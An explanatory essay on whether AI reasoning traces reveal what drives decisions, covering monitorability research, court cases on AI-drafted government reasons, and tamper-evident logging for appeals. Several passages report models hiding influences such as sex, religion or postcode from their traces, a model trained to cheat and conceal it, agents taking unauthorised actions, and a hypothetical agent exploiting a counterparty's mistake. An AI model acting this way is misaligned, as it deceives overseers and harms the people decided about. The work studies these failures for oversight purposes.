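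How useful an incomplete trace is depends on what the reader needs to know. An engineer looking for an error in a calculation can learn a lot from one. But if an applicant was refused because of her surname, a trace that omits this hides the cause from her as effectively as a lie would, even if the omission wasn't meant to deceive.

### When the model needs the trace

In 2025, Emmons and others made a better argument for trusting traces. They argued that some tasks are too hard for a model to do internally, so it has to write out intermediate results, which someone can read. In their view, the earlier failures had occurred on tasks where the trace wasn't necessary and could be a rationalization of an answer the model already had.

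Their experiments supported the argument. Bürger and colleagues describe them as showing perfect or nearly perfect monitorability, which is how well a reader of the trace can detect or predict the model behaviour that matters for oversight. Monitorability is a more practical standard than faithfulness. A trace that left out most of a model's calculations could still be monitorable if it reliably revealed an attempt to cheat.

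A second paper led by Emmons, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), used an AI judge to grade traces from hard problems that models had solved. The judge rated whether a person could follow each trace and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Five models scored between 95% and 99.9% on both measures. The researchers stress that this is not a test of faithfulness. A trace could contain a complete argument about the hydrant and get full marks even if the surname had also influenced the answer.

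Bürger and colleagues tested whether influences on an answer can stay hidden when the model needs a trace to reach it. In their clearest example, the model Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient. They considered only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. They then removed one fact at a time and ran each version up to 2,000 times.

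The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field headed "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never gave either as a reason. A trace that only repeated the patient's sex at the start didn't count as giving it as a reason, because models often restate all the facts before reasoning about some of them.

The model couldn't have reached the answer without these traces, so they can't have been rationalizations of an answer it already had. But it may have needed the trace for other parts of the problem and taken account of the patient's sex separately at the end. To test this, the researchers took traces written without the patient's sex, stopped each one where the likely answer had settled, inserted the missing fact and asked for an immediate answer. The inserted fact had only about 7% of its full effect. For the thyroxine field, the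 figure was about 14%.

So these facts mostly affected the answer by changing the model's written reasoning, without appearing in it as reasons. A surname could do the same by leading the model to write the hydrant argument.

Bürger and colleagues suggest that a trace should reveal a factor when the model has to spend many consecutive steps working on it. This seems plausible and would explain why Emmons and others got better results, but Bürger's team didn't test it. They tested models only up to 31 billion parameters, and medical facts are only a stand-in for dangerous behaviour. A model could also get full marks on their score by claiming in every trace that every fact had influenced it.

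### Monitorability of current models

The necessity argument covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, raised this concern. According to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI reported that Astra was substantially less monitorable than earlier models and could do many more tasks with no trace at all. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor could see everything.

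OpenAI also found that Astra was much better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its trace. A model would probably need this ability to hide its reasoning deliberately, though having the ability doesn't mean that it does so.

OpenAI says the evidence that Astra could evade its monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to evade them. The company has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. These findings are reassuring about how often Astra misbehaves, but when it does, a monitor that reads traces still has less evidence to work with.

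Davies and Bearman compared what the three leading American developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though its traces remained readable and informative. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its trace than an earlier Mythos model when given the most effective prompt. Anthropic still found some unfaithful reasoning in its models, but less in the more powerful ones.

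These reports are hard to compare because each company uses its own tests and outsiders usually can't repeat them. Davies and Bearman recommend testing separately for hidden influences, for steps that don't matter to the answer and for information concealed in the wording. None of the three companies reports a full set of such tests.

Traces are still useful for catching serious misconduct. After OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the actions if it had been running. This is the company's own untested judgment, but a trace that openly plans a break-in is much easier to spot than one that omits the influence of a surname.

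### Training models to write more informative traces

Training might make traces more informative. However, penalising bad intentions that appear in the trace can teach a model to hide them and carry on misbehaving, according to research cited by Davies and Bearman. Ordinary training on problems with checkable answers sometimes makes traces easier to monitor, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that this depends strongly on the training data. The gains also didn't come from models relying more on their traces.

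Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its trace makes its output easier to predict. They sample several traces for the same prompt, each with its own output. Using the earlier notation, with prompt *x*, trace *c* and answer *a*, and leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward is

log *P*(*a* | *x*, *c*) − log[average of *P*(*a* | *x*, *c*ₖ) over all the sampled traces *c*ₖ]

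Suppose the probability of a refusal is 0.9 after the trace that led to it, but averages 0.45 across all the traces sampled for that application. The trace makes the refusal twice as likely as average, so the model is rewarded for writing it. If every trace made a refusal equally likely, the reward would be zero. The method concentrates on the least informative traces and penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, so that it has less incentive to invent a private code.

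In one experiment, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which reduced the traces' monitorability. On one set of science questions, the new training recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost monitorability.

They also tested a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it. At first it cheated on 86.3% of tasks, and a monitor reading its traces caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, it cheated on 26.6% of tasks and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest solutions. Nobody yet knows how well the method would work on a leading model that had learned on its own to hide its reasoning.

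The reward also measures how well the trace predicts the answer, not whether the trace reveals what influenced it. A model would earn a high reward if its hydrant argument reliably led to a refusal, even if a surname it never mentioned had prompted the argument.

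## AI-written reasons before courts and regulators

Judges have begun to review official decisions whose written reasons appear to come partly from a language model. In two American cases from 2026, the government lost at least in part because of what that text contained. In each case the problems were visible in ordinary documents, so neither judge had to work out what had happened inside a model.

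### Studies that nobody could find

In late June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services rewrote the terms of its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which funds local projects. The department announced the new terms and cancelled most existing grants within 72 hours, according to *Hennepin County v. HHS*, a page by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the changes. Several counties and nonprofit groups sued.

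The department had cited public health research in its new grant documents. Judge Christopher Cooper looked at seven of the cited articles. Two appeared to be entirely made up and three others were not in the journals named, according to a press account quoted in Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). Cooper called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He was inferring the use of AI from the kind of mistake, and a careless person could have made some of the same ones.

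On 19 August, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) blocked much of the new policy while the case continues. Cooper's provisional view was that the changes were probably arbitrary. K-12 Dive reports that he did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether his court had the power to.

The department recorded its reasons in time, so the rule against late reasons would not have excluded them. They failed because some of the evidence behind them seems not to exist. It is less clear why officials changed the policy. They could have believed a model's descriptions of studies that were never written, or they could have settled on the policy first and then asked for research to support it. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an unsigned analysis, points out that the missing studies are cited exactly where the law required evidence.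 That fits the second explanation better, but it is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

An invented study is also among the easiest AI errors to catch, since anyone can check whether the study exists. A reader would find it much harder to tell that a real study supporting the policy played no part in anyone's decision to adopt it.

### The spreadsheet behind 1,057 cancelled grants

The other case produced a far better record of how officials used AI. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, archives and museum projects. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued, and they won in May 2026.

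In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the ruling that decided the case, McMahon found that Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, both in their twenties, had chosen which grants to cancel. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the President's office, and neither had experience awarding grants or judging humanities projects.

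NEH staff had already rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that the President had told agencies to stop funding, and had marked many "N/A". To find more grants to cancel among those marked "N/A", Fox pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh ever looked at the grant applications.

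Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". ChatGPT had answered yes for a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws, giving the reason that it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also answered yes for a whaling museum's new pavilion, giving the reason that the museum wanted visitors to have an "inclusive" experience. The government cancelled 1,057 grants after marking them as related to DEI.

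Two of the answers look like a rough version of the surname test. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, saying it would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature, saying the project "focuses on veterans". The projects differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. But McMahon found that they were treated differently because of race, and the stated rationales support her finding.

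Grant holders learned none of this from their cancellation letters. DOGE told them that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and the NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. DOGE staff wrote and sent the letters in the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, and typed his signature. McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT.

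After the grant holders sued, the government produced 27 documents and presented them as the complete record of the decision. They included no explanation, written at the time, of how the grants were chosen. McMahon ordered a fuller search, and the government handed over about 3,700 more documents. The court learned about the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT only after that.

The emails also showed who had made the decision. On 1 April McDonald told Fox that there was no justification for cancelling projects with no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. When lawyers questioned him later, McDonald claimed that he had been "the final decider". McMahon did not believe him, because of the email and because he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not.

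However, a record made at the time can be less believable than a later account, as another email from the same week shows. On 31 March Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House, and that the claim was a tactic to hurry McDonald along. Cavanaugh's account is more believable because he had little to gain by admitting that his team had bluffed.

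### How much did ChatGPT decide?

Once ChatGPT had linked a grant to DEI, the grant was almost certain to be cancelled. The government could not name a case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT about such a link and kept the grant. In that sense, ChatGPT's answers helped to select grants for cancellation.

But grants had little protection even when ChatGPT answered no. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden survived. McDonald testified that he understood the aim to be close to a "clean slate". Many of the 1,057 grants might therefore have been cancelled whatever ChatGPT wrote, in which case its rationales partly justified what DOGE already wanted to do. McMahon similarly suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them.

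The plaintiffs did not need to resolve this question to win, because the government had treated a perceived link to DEI as grounds for cancellation. That was unlawful whether or not the label was accurate or a particular grant would have survived without it.

The government also argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that an agency is responsible for the classifications it adopts. She compared the argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for made-up cases in a brief. Being responsible for the words does not make them a true account of anyone's thinking, and the same is true when a doctor signs an AI-drafted note.

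McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the ruling does not establish whether AI-written reasons can satisfy that Act.

The plaintiffs could prove what happened because Fox's spreadsheets contained the descriptions he gave ChatGPT and the answers he got back. DOGE staff also used a messaging app that deleted messages automatically, and McMahon refused to penalise the government for the lost messages, partly because the surviving documents were already enough. If Fox had kept only the yes or no, the link between the rationales and race, religion and sex would have been much harder to prove.

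### What an agency should have to show

Since *Chenery*, American courts have judged an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted. Contributors to a symposium on the Notice & Comment blog disagree about how this rule applies when a model helped produce the reasons.

In the strictest proposal, *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping argues that a model's explanation must be faithful to the process that produced its answer, so an accurate-sounding justification composed afterwards would not be enough. Ideally, Ping says, an agency's model would be able to describe the actual steps it took in enough detail for a person or another model to repeat them in principle. Ping does not think reasoning traces are good enough yet, and worries that officials will trust a plausible explanation too readily.

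*Chenery* does not require courts to investigate whether an agency's stated ground was the real one, and they rarely do. If they required a model's stated reasons to be faithful, they would be holding software to a higher standard than a cabinet secretary.

There are decent arguments for doing that. Judges avoid questioning officials about their thinking partly out of respect for another branch of government, and they owe no such respect to a model. An investigator can also rerun a model with one fact changed, which is impossible with an official. But no agency could currently promise a faithful explanation for a complicated decision, so Ping's standard would rule out many uses of AI. Being able to repeat the steps is not enough either, because a biased model could produce the same false reason every time.

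Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, focus more on what people do. They discuss a DOGE plan to use AI to help scrap half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. At that speed, an official would get through 100,000 comments in under 17 minutes.

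Ascher and Lewis argue that the Act requires an agency to think a problem through, and that an official who merely approves a model's output has not done so. The agency would also risk a finding that it contrived its reasons to support a decision it had already made. They add that an AI system instructed to defend the proposal may be unable to take a critical comment seriously, whereas a human official with strong opinions can still change their mind.

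A duty to deliberate is hard to enforce, though. The 12-minute limit is damning because someone wrote it down. Another agency could schedule two hours for each review and still approve everything without reading it, and a court would seldom let challengers question the officials about how they conducted the reviews.

Ascher and Lewis's other proposed requirement is more practical. Agencies that rely on mathematical models already have to explain their assumptions and methods. An agency that uses a language model would similarly have to explain, in documents a court could read, why it chose that model, how it wrote the prompts, how it checked the results and why it considers them reliable. Fox could not have explained this well, since he admitted he did not know what ChatGPT understood DEI to mean.

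Ascher and Lewis quote a court's statement that "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer". Coglianese quotes it too, in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, but takes a more relaxed view of what it requires. He thinks an agency may rely on an AI tool if it can show that the tool does a job better than people do, and that deliberately refusing to use such a tool would almost certainly be arbitrary.

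Testing a model works best for tasks that come up often. Before letting a model estimate the distance between food carts and hydrants, the city could test it on a thousand old applications and compare the results with tape measurements. There is no equivalent test for a decision such as the national limit on ozone, because the government sets only one such limit and nobody can count how often the model gets it right. Coglianese found that ChatGPT would recommend lowering the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion and confidently give reasons. Officials would still have to compare the alternatives and their effects on health themselves.

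Coglianese also gives an example of what can happen without validation. DOGE used a language model to look for contracts in the veterans' health system that did not directly support patient care, and the model flagged some that provided critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its output.

Validation is a sensible requirement, but it tests the quality of decisions across many cases, and an applicant who has just lost her licence wants to know about her own. She can check a disputed distance by measuring it again. But if a model has judged her "unlikely to comply with hygiene rules", she can't learn from a good accuracy score whether her surname contributed to that judgment.

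Other lawyers expect courts to ignore how a rule was written and ask only whether the published reasons make sense and whether the evidence supports them. Of these positions, this is the closest to ordinary practice. This approach would have been enough to catch the missing studies in the teen pregnancy case, but it would have missed most of what mattered at the NEH, where the letters did not mention ChatGPT or DEI.

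### Whether someone else can consider a case for you

The law professor Frank Pasquale objects to AI-written decisions because, he argues, officials cannot delegate their duty to consider a case. His objection has little to do with accuracy, and he relies partly on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian decision from 1995.

Robert Tickner, the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs, banned the building of a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. The law required him to consider the public's submissions first. Some of these described sacred knowledge that only women were allowed to read, so Tickner left them for a female adviser to read. The court held that he had not considered them, because considering a submission requires an "active intellectual process" by the minister himself. The ban was therefore invalid.

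The law had given the job to Tickner, so nobody had to show that the adviser had misunderstood anything or that Tickner would have decided differently if he had read the submissions. This is close to the original argument in *Chenery*, where the Supreme Court would not supply a judgment that Congress had left to the Commission.

Pasquale's more recent example is Nevada, which arranged for an AI system to read the transcripts of unemployment benefit appeals and draft rulings for human referees to check. A referee can correct every factual mistake in such a draft without asking whether the claimant should have won, and on Pasquale's view that referee has not considered the appeal.

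It is hard to decide how far the argument reaches. Tickner lost because the statute in that case required the minister to consider the submissions himself. Junior staff lawfully make many government decisions, and ministers routinely rely on staff summaries. A court would have to check whether each law requires a particular person's judgment, and then decide whether using software is more like asking for a summary or handing over the decision. Pasquale's argument is strongest for hearings, because claimants are entitled to expect that whoever rules on their appeal has listened to them.

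### Laws that require the real reason

Under an existing US lending rule, the cause of a decision matters more than the date of the explanation. The rule, Regulation B, implements a law against discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for turning someone down. Under the official commentary, these must be the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If an applicant lost points for the age of their car, the lender has to disclose that, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

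Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision, and it can write the reasons after deciding. The regulation therefore accepts some post hoc explanations, provided they are true. A rationalization would break the rule even if the lender wrote it down before the refusal.

With an old-fashioned scorecard, a lender can read the main reasons for a refusal straight off the card. An applicant might lose 40 points for high debts, 25 for a short job history and 5 for an old car. If a language model reads the same application and writes "income too low", the lender doesn't know whether income was the reason for the refusal. To find out, it would have to run something like the faithfulness experiments, for example by raising the income in the file and checking whether the model still refuses. The lender can safely use the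 model to refuse applicants only if it can find out why the model refuses them.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to log events automatically while they operate, which amounts to a provenance record. Article 86 lets people who are seriously affected by certain decisions ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

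Neither article expressly requires anyone to show that the explanation matches what caused the system's output. A benefits office could keep perfect logs, describe the system's role correctly and list the main points of its decision without discovering that a surname had affected the result. The high-risk list includes assessing people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for essential public benefits, but probably not deciding who gets a licence to sell food from a cart.

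Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main duties for listed high-risk uses, including logging, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it concerns decisions based on the same systems, so it may have little practical effect before then.

Colorado passed a statute in 2026 to replace its 2024 AI law. From 1 January 2027, organisations that use automated systems for important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans, will have to explain an unfavourable decision and the part the system played in it. Like the EU's rule, this will give people something to challenge, but it is more useful to know which facts influenced the system than to know only that it played a part.

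### Traces as evidence in private disputes

Companies have more freedom than governments to decide what counts as evidence in disputes with each other. In Hoffman's example of the buyer's and supplier's software agents, either company might want to use the trace from the other's agent to show how that agent interpreted the ambiguous term.

Hoffman doubts that a trace should count as testimony. A lawyer can ask a human negotiator what they meant, point out contradictions and remind them that they are under oath, but cannot do any of this with a saved trace. Hoffman has drafted a contract clause that companies could use to exclude such traces as evidence.

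In many disputes about meaning, the companies would lose little by agreeing to this exclusion. American courts generally interpret a contract by asking how a reasonable person would understand its words, so one side's private thoughts often matter little. The exclusion would also save both companies from paying lawyers to search enormous logs for an embarrassing sentence. They could still rely on the messages the agents exchanged and on records of what each agent had authority to do.

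The clause looks less attractive if one of the agents behaved badly. Suppose the supplier's agent wrote in its trace that the buyer's agent had misread the price as including delivery, and that it should close the deal before anyone noticed. In contract law, it matters whether one side knew about the other's mistake. The trace might not prove why the supplier's agent closed the deal, but it would be good evidence that the information was available to it. A blanket exclusion would keep that evidence out, which would protect the supplier and hurt the buyer.

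A narrower clause could keep traces out of arguments about what the words mean but allow them as evidence of fraud or a known mistake. Any such clause binds only the companies, so a regulator investigating the supplier could still ask for the trace.

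## Which safeguards against rationalization work for AI systems

Most safeguards in law, accounting, science and medicine are designed for people, who may forget or disguise their real reasons and who want to avoid being overruled, fined or embarrassed. A language model doesn't remember an earlier decision unless someone supplies the record, and it loses no pay or licence when a court rejects its reasons. Safeguards that depend on fear or memory are therefore much less effective with AI, while those that rely on dates and independent copies still work fairly well.

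In an invented example, a benefits office uses an AI system to decide claims. In March the system refuses a woman's claim, and the letter gives a missed interview as the reason. She did miss the interview, and the office's rules allow refusal on that ground, but she suspects the real reason was where she lives.

The table shows where each safeguard is already in use and whether it needs a decider who fears consequences or remembers reasons.

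| Safeguard | US agencies | Accounting and tax | Preregistration | Clinical records | Needs fear or memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding later explanations | Yes | Hedges | No | No | Fear, if the aim is a more careful decision |
| A plan filed first | Rarely | Hedges | Yes | Clinical trials | Neither, if someone checks it |
| A dated record held elsewhere | Rarely | Option grants | Public registries | Rarely | Neither |
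| Visible amendment | After a remand | Audit files | Registry histories | Yes | Memory, if the decider supplies the addition |
| No record, no benefit | Decision goes back | Hedge accounting | Registered reports | Some US billing | Neither, if software enforces it |
| Penalties | Rarely | Fines | Retraction | Tribunals, lawsuits | Fear |

### Excluding later explanations

When the claimant appeals in April, the office could ask the model to explain the refusal. An exclusion rule would keep that explanation out of the appeal. The case for exclusion is stronger for a model than for a human official, who might remember a true reason that nobody wrote down. A model can also write fifty other plausible grounds for refusal in a few minutes, and the claimant could hardly answer them all.

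The rule would let her challenge a fixed reason, but it would not prove that the missed interview caused the refusal. It also would not make the model more careful, because the threat of having to decide again does not affect how the model handles the next claim unless someone changes the model or its instructions.

The office would have to decide in advance which text counts as its reasons. It may hold a trace, a summary of the trace and a letter, and if they differ, it shouldn't be free to pick the most convenient one later.

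The rule also needs an exception for tests run after the decision. If an investigator reruns the claim in May, the results are evidence about the system and add no new ground for refusing the claim. Excluding everything produced after March would keep out the best evidence of whether her address mattered.

### Filing a plan before the decision

A plan filed in advance is most useful as a check on the people who run the system. The office could register the model version, the instructions, the settings and the number of times it will run each claim. Without a fixed number of runs, an official who wanted a refusal could run the claim again until the model refused it. If the model refuses a particular claim 40% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal in five runs is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%, by the same arithmetic that makes p-hacking work.

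The plan should also include a way for anyone to check the office's promises. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim about an AI agent must specify four things before anyone can audit it: the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A person reviews every refusal" fails this test. The office could instead state that a named official opened the full file before each refusal letter went out in March, and offer the document system's log as evidence.

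Asking the model to write its own plan for each claim is less useful if the claimant's whole file is already in the prompt, because her postcode can affect the criteria as easily as the decision. It would be better to have the model write its criteria, such as what counts as a good excuse for missing an interview, before it sees the file. Software could then report any departure from them. The model might still apply the criteria unevenly, but it couldn't have tailored them to her. Alternatively, the office could write one set of criteria for all claimants.

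### Giving someone else a dated record

The office keeps its own files, and so did the audit firm whose partner led colleagues in backdating papers. An outside body can guard against this without reading the claimant's details if the office sends it a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, sets out such a procedure for AI agents. For the refused claim, it would work like this:

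1. As soon as the system decides, software captures the application, the instructions, the model version, the trace and the decision.
2. The software puts all this into a fixed format, with set rules for dates, characters and the order of fields. Otherwise an extra space would change the hash of a record that still meant the same thing.
3. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns the file into 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, while changing "attended" to "missed" produces a completely different one.
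4. The office sends only the hash to an outside body, such as a timestamping service, which records when it arrived.
5. On appeal, the office hands over the file. The claimant's expert recalculates the hash and compares it with the outside copy. If the two match, nobody has altered the file since the outside body received the hash.

The outside body can't recover the file from the hash. But if the file is short and predictable, someone could guess its contents by hashing likely versions, so the office should add a long random number to the file before hashing it and keep that number with the file. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for logging what agents have permission to do, uses hashes in place of sensitive details so that an organisation can disclose the details later without storing personal data in bulk. It adds that timestamps from a qualified provider carry a presumption of integrity under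 EU law.

A matching hash proves that the file existed by a certain time and has not changed since. As Brömme acknowledges, it doesn't prove that the contents are true, or that the software captured the real exchange. A dishonest office could hash an invented trace. It could also hash two versions, one citing the missed interview and the other citing undeclared income, and later produce whichever suited it.

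Linking the records makes this harder. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, uses the standard formula

*h*ᵢ = SHA256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *c*ᵢ)

where *c*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and ‖ means joining the two together. Anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain at that point. But an office that controls the whole log can keep two complete chains. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) tested this on a log of 10,000 events and found that each version looked valid on its own. Only a copy of the hashes anchored outside the system made the conflict detectable.

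An action that was never logged is a harder problem. In an example from Zhao, an agent's log is signed, passes every check and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. Zhao also proves that checking the agent's log more closely can't help. If two histories differ only in an email that the log leaves out, the log is identical in both, so no check of the log alone can tell them apart.

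*Hearsay* (2026) tested the value of an outside record. According to Zhao, the researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them. The researchers also had a log kept outside the software, which contained every request to the model and every reply, and a program that checked each log against the other flagged all 28. Giving a reader the outside log did not by itself produce better answers.

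Zhao points out that the logging duty in the EU's AI Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The office could name a second record-keeper itself. For instance, it could check its log of refusals against the letters its printing contractor sent out.

None of this establishes what caused the refusal. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agents' work, guarantees only a record of what the agent observably did, not of what the model "thought". Hashing an encrypted trace would likewise prove only that the office hadn't replaced it.

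### Corrections and missing records

If the office learns in April that the claimant was in hospital on the day of the interview, it should add this to the file and leave the March record unchanged. Software can enforce this easily. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that makes each decision record permanent and puts corrections in later records that refer back to it.

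Visible amendment is less useful for recovering a model's reasons. A GP can add a forgotten fact to a patient's notes from memory, but the model has no memory in April of what it left out in March. Any new information about why it refused the claim has to come from a log, a test or a person who was involved. The amendment should identify the source and give the version of any model whose text it includes.

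Denying a benefit when the record is missing transfers to AI systems much better, because the block works whether or not anyone fears a penalty. A company without hedge documents can't use hedge accounting, and the benefits office could likewise program its systems to block any refusal without a complete record. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an approved action produces a signed receipt, and the rules for the next action can require that receipt.

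When a record is missing, the office still has to decide who bears the loss. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes withholding any lasting action that lacks a complete record. For a benefit claim, that could wrongly hurt the claimant, because leaving her unpaid also has lasting effects. Since the office controls the records, it should pay her or decide again quickly when one is missing.

Zhao would call such a case "undecidable" and report the lost log separately, without assuming that anyone broke the policy. This is sensible for an auditor who has to report facts. But if undecidable cases were resolved in the office's favor, the office would have a reason to lose its logs.

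Requiring a record also screens out less when a model writes it, because a model can complete any form in seconds, while a person has to put some thought into a hedge document. The software should therefore check for evidence the model can't supply, such as an entry from the interview booking system showing that nobody attended.

### Who can be penalised

Penalties are the safeguard that transfers least well to AI systems. A model has no money or career to lose, and Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Follow the Norm* that AI systems lack the legal personhood they would need to be accountable themselves. A developer can retrain a faulty model, but that is closer to repair than to deterrence.

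Regulators can still fine the office or the developer. An official who backdates a log or hides rerun results has done something wrong, but officials are harder to blame for a postcode effect that no trace mentioned, unless the law required the office to test for such effects. Penalizing the office for failing to test would probably be more useful than penalizing it for an unfaithful trace, since the office can control whether it runs the tests.

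Telling the model that a strict reviewer will read its reasons is not enough either. Such a warning can make people more careful, but an instruction may change a model's stated reasons without making them truer. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three fairly small models on norm-breaking advice, which made their stated reasons more self-interested. System prompts, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model, could suppress or bring out this pattern. The office's own prompt may therefore affect the reasons a reviewer later reads.

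### Rerunning the refused claim

An appeal body can have a model decide the same claim 100 times with no memory of the earlier attempts, which it can't do with a human official. In the invented case, an investigator runs the original claim 100 times, then does the same with two altered versions.

| Version of the claim | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original: interview missed, her own postcode | 92 |
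| Interview attended, her own postcode | 88 |
| Interview missed, different postcode | 40 |

The reason in the letter now looks weak. Recording the interview as attended reduced refusals by only 4 percentage points. With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so the true effect could be zero. Changing the postcode reduced refusals by 52 points, with a margin of about 11. The postcode influenced at least 57% of the refusals of the original claim, calculated as the excess fraction, (0.92 − 0.40) / 0.92.

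Missed interviews may still matter for people with other postcodes. The system may refuse nearly everyone with her postcode but, elsewhere, refuse people who miss interviews. The interview would then make little difference in her case, because her postcode was enough by itself. To test this, the investigator needs a fourth version with both facts changed. If it produces 5 refusals instead of 40, missing an interview greatly increases the chance of refusal for people with the other postcode. If it produces about 40, the interview hardly matters for either postcode.

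The original refusal was a single run, so no number of reruns can show that the postcode caused it. A new postcode may also imply other differences, such as lower rents or a longer journey to the interview, so the investigator should try several. The postcode could also be a lawful ground for refusal, for instance if the office serves only one district.

The refusal might also be correct under the office's rules, since the claimant did miss the interview. The reruns would then suggest that the system applies a valid rule much more harshly to people from some places than to people from others. Many people would consider that a good reason to reopen her claim, but the reruns can't show whether the law requires it.

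The eight approvals may also be awkward for the office, because they mean that the same claim with the same evidence succeeds about one time in twelve. Human officials may be just as inconsistent, but that is much harder to prove.

All of this requires a provenance record complete enough to recreate the March run. The test may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model.

Researchers can also restart a model partway through a trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured answer B. They chose traces that never mentioned the hint, copied the opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and ran the model 100 times from that point. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so a reviewer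 looking for one decisive false sentence might not find one.

The same researchers gave another small model identical résumés under different names. The name affected which points the model raised, and in turn its decision. On average, differences in the content of the traces accounted for 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and White men. In the benefit case, the postcode might similarly lead the model to dwell on the missed interview. Macar and colleagues consider their method too computationally demanding for live monitoring, but it could be used in an appeal, where an answer isn't needed within seconds.

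### Looking for influences nobody suspects

The claimant suspected her postcode, but often nobody will have guessed which fact to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such facts in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads a sample of cases and suggests facts that might affect the decision. It then writes two versions of each case, one with the fact and one without. The researchers flag a fact if it reliably changes decisions but the traces cite it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

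Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application gave the applicant a minority religion instead of a majority one. Religion was cited as a reason in only 12.4% of the pairs of applications where the decision changed. In one pair, the same debt ratio was described as an insurmountable problem in one reasoning trace and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. The search also found influences that earlier hand-built tests had missed, such as a preference in three models for loan applicants who appeared to speak good English.

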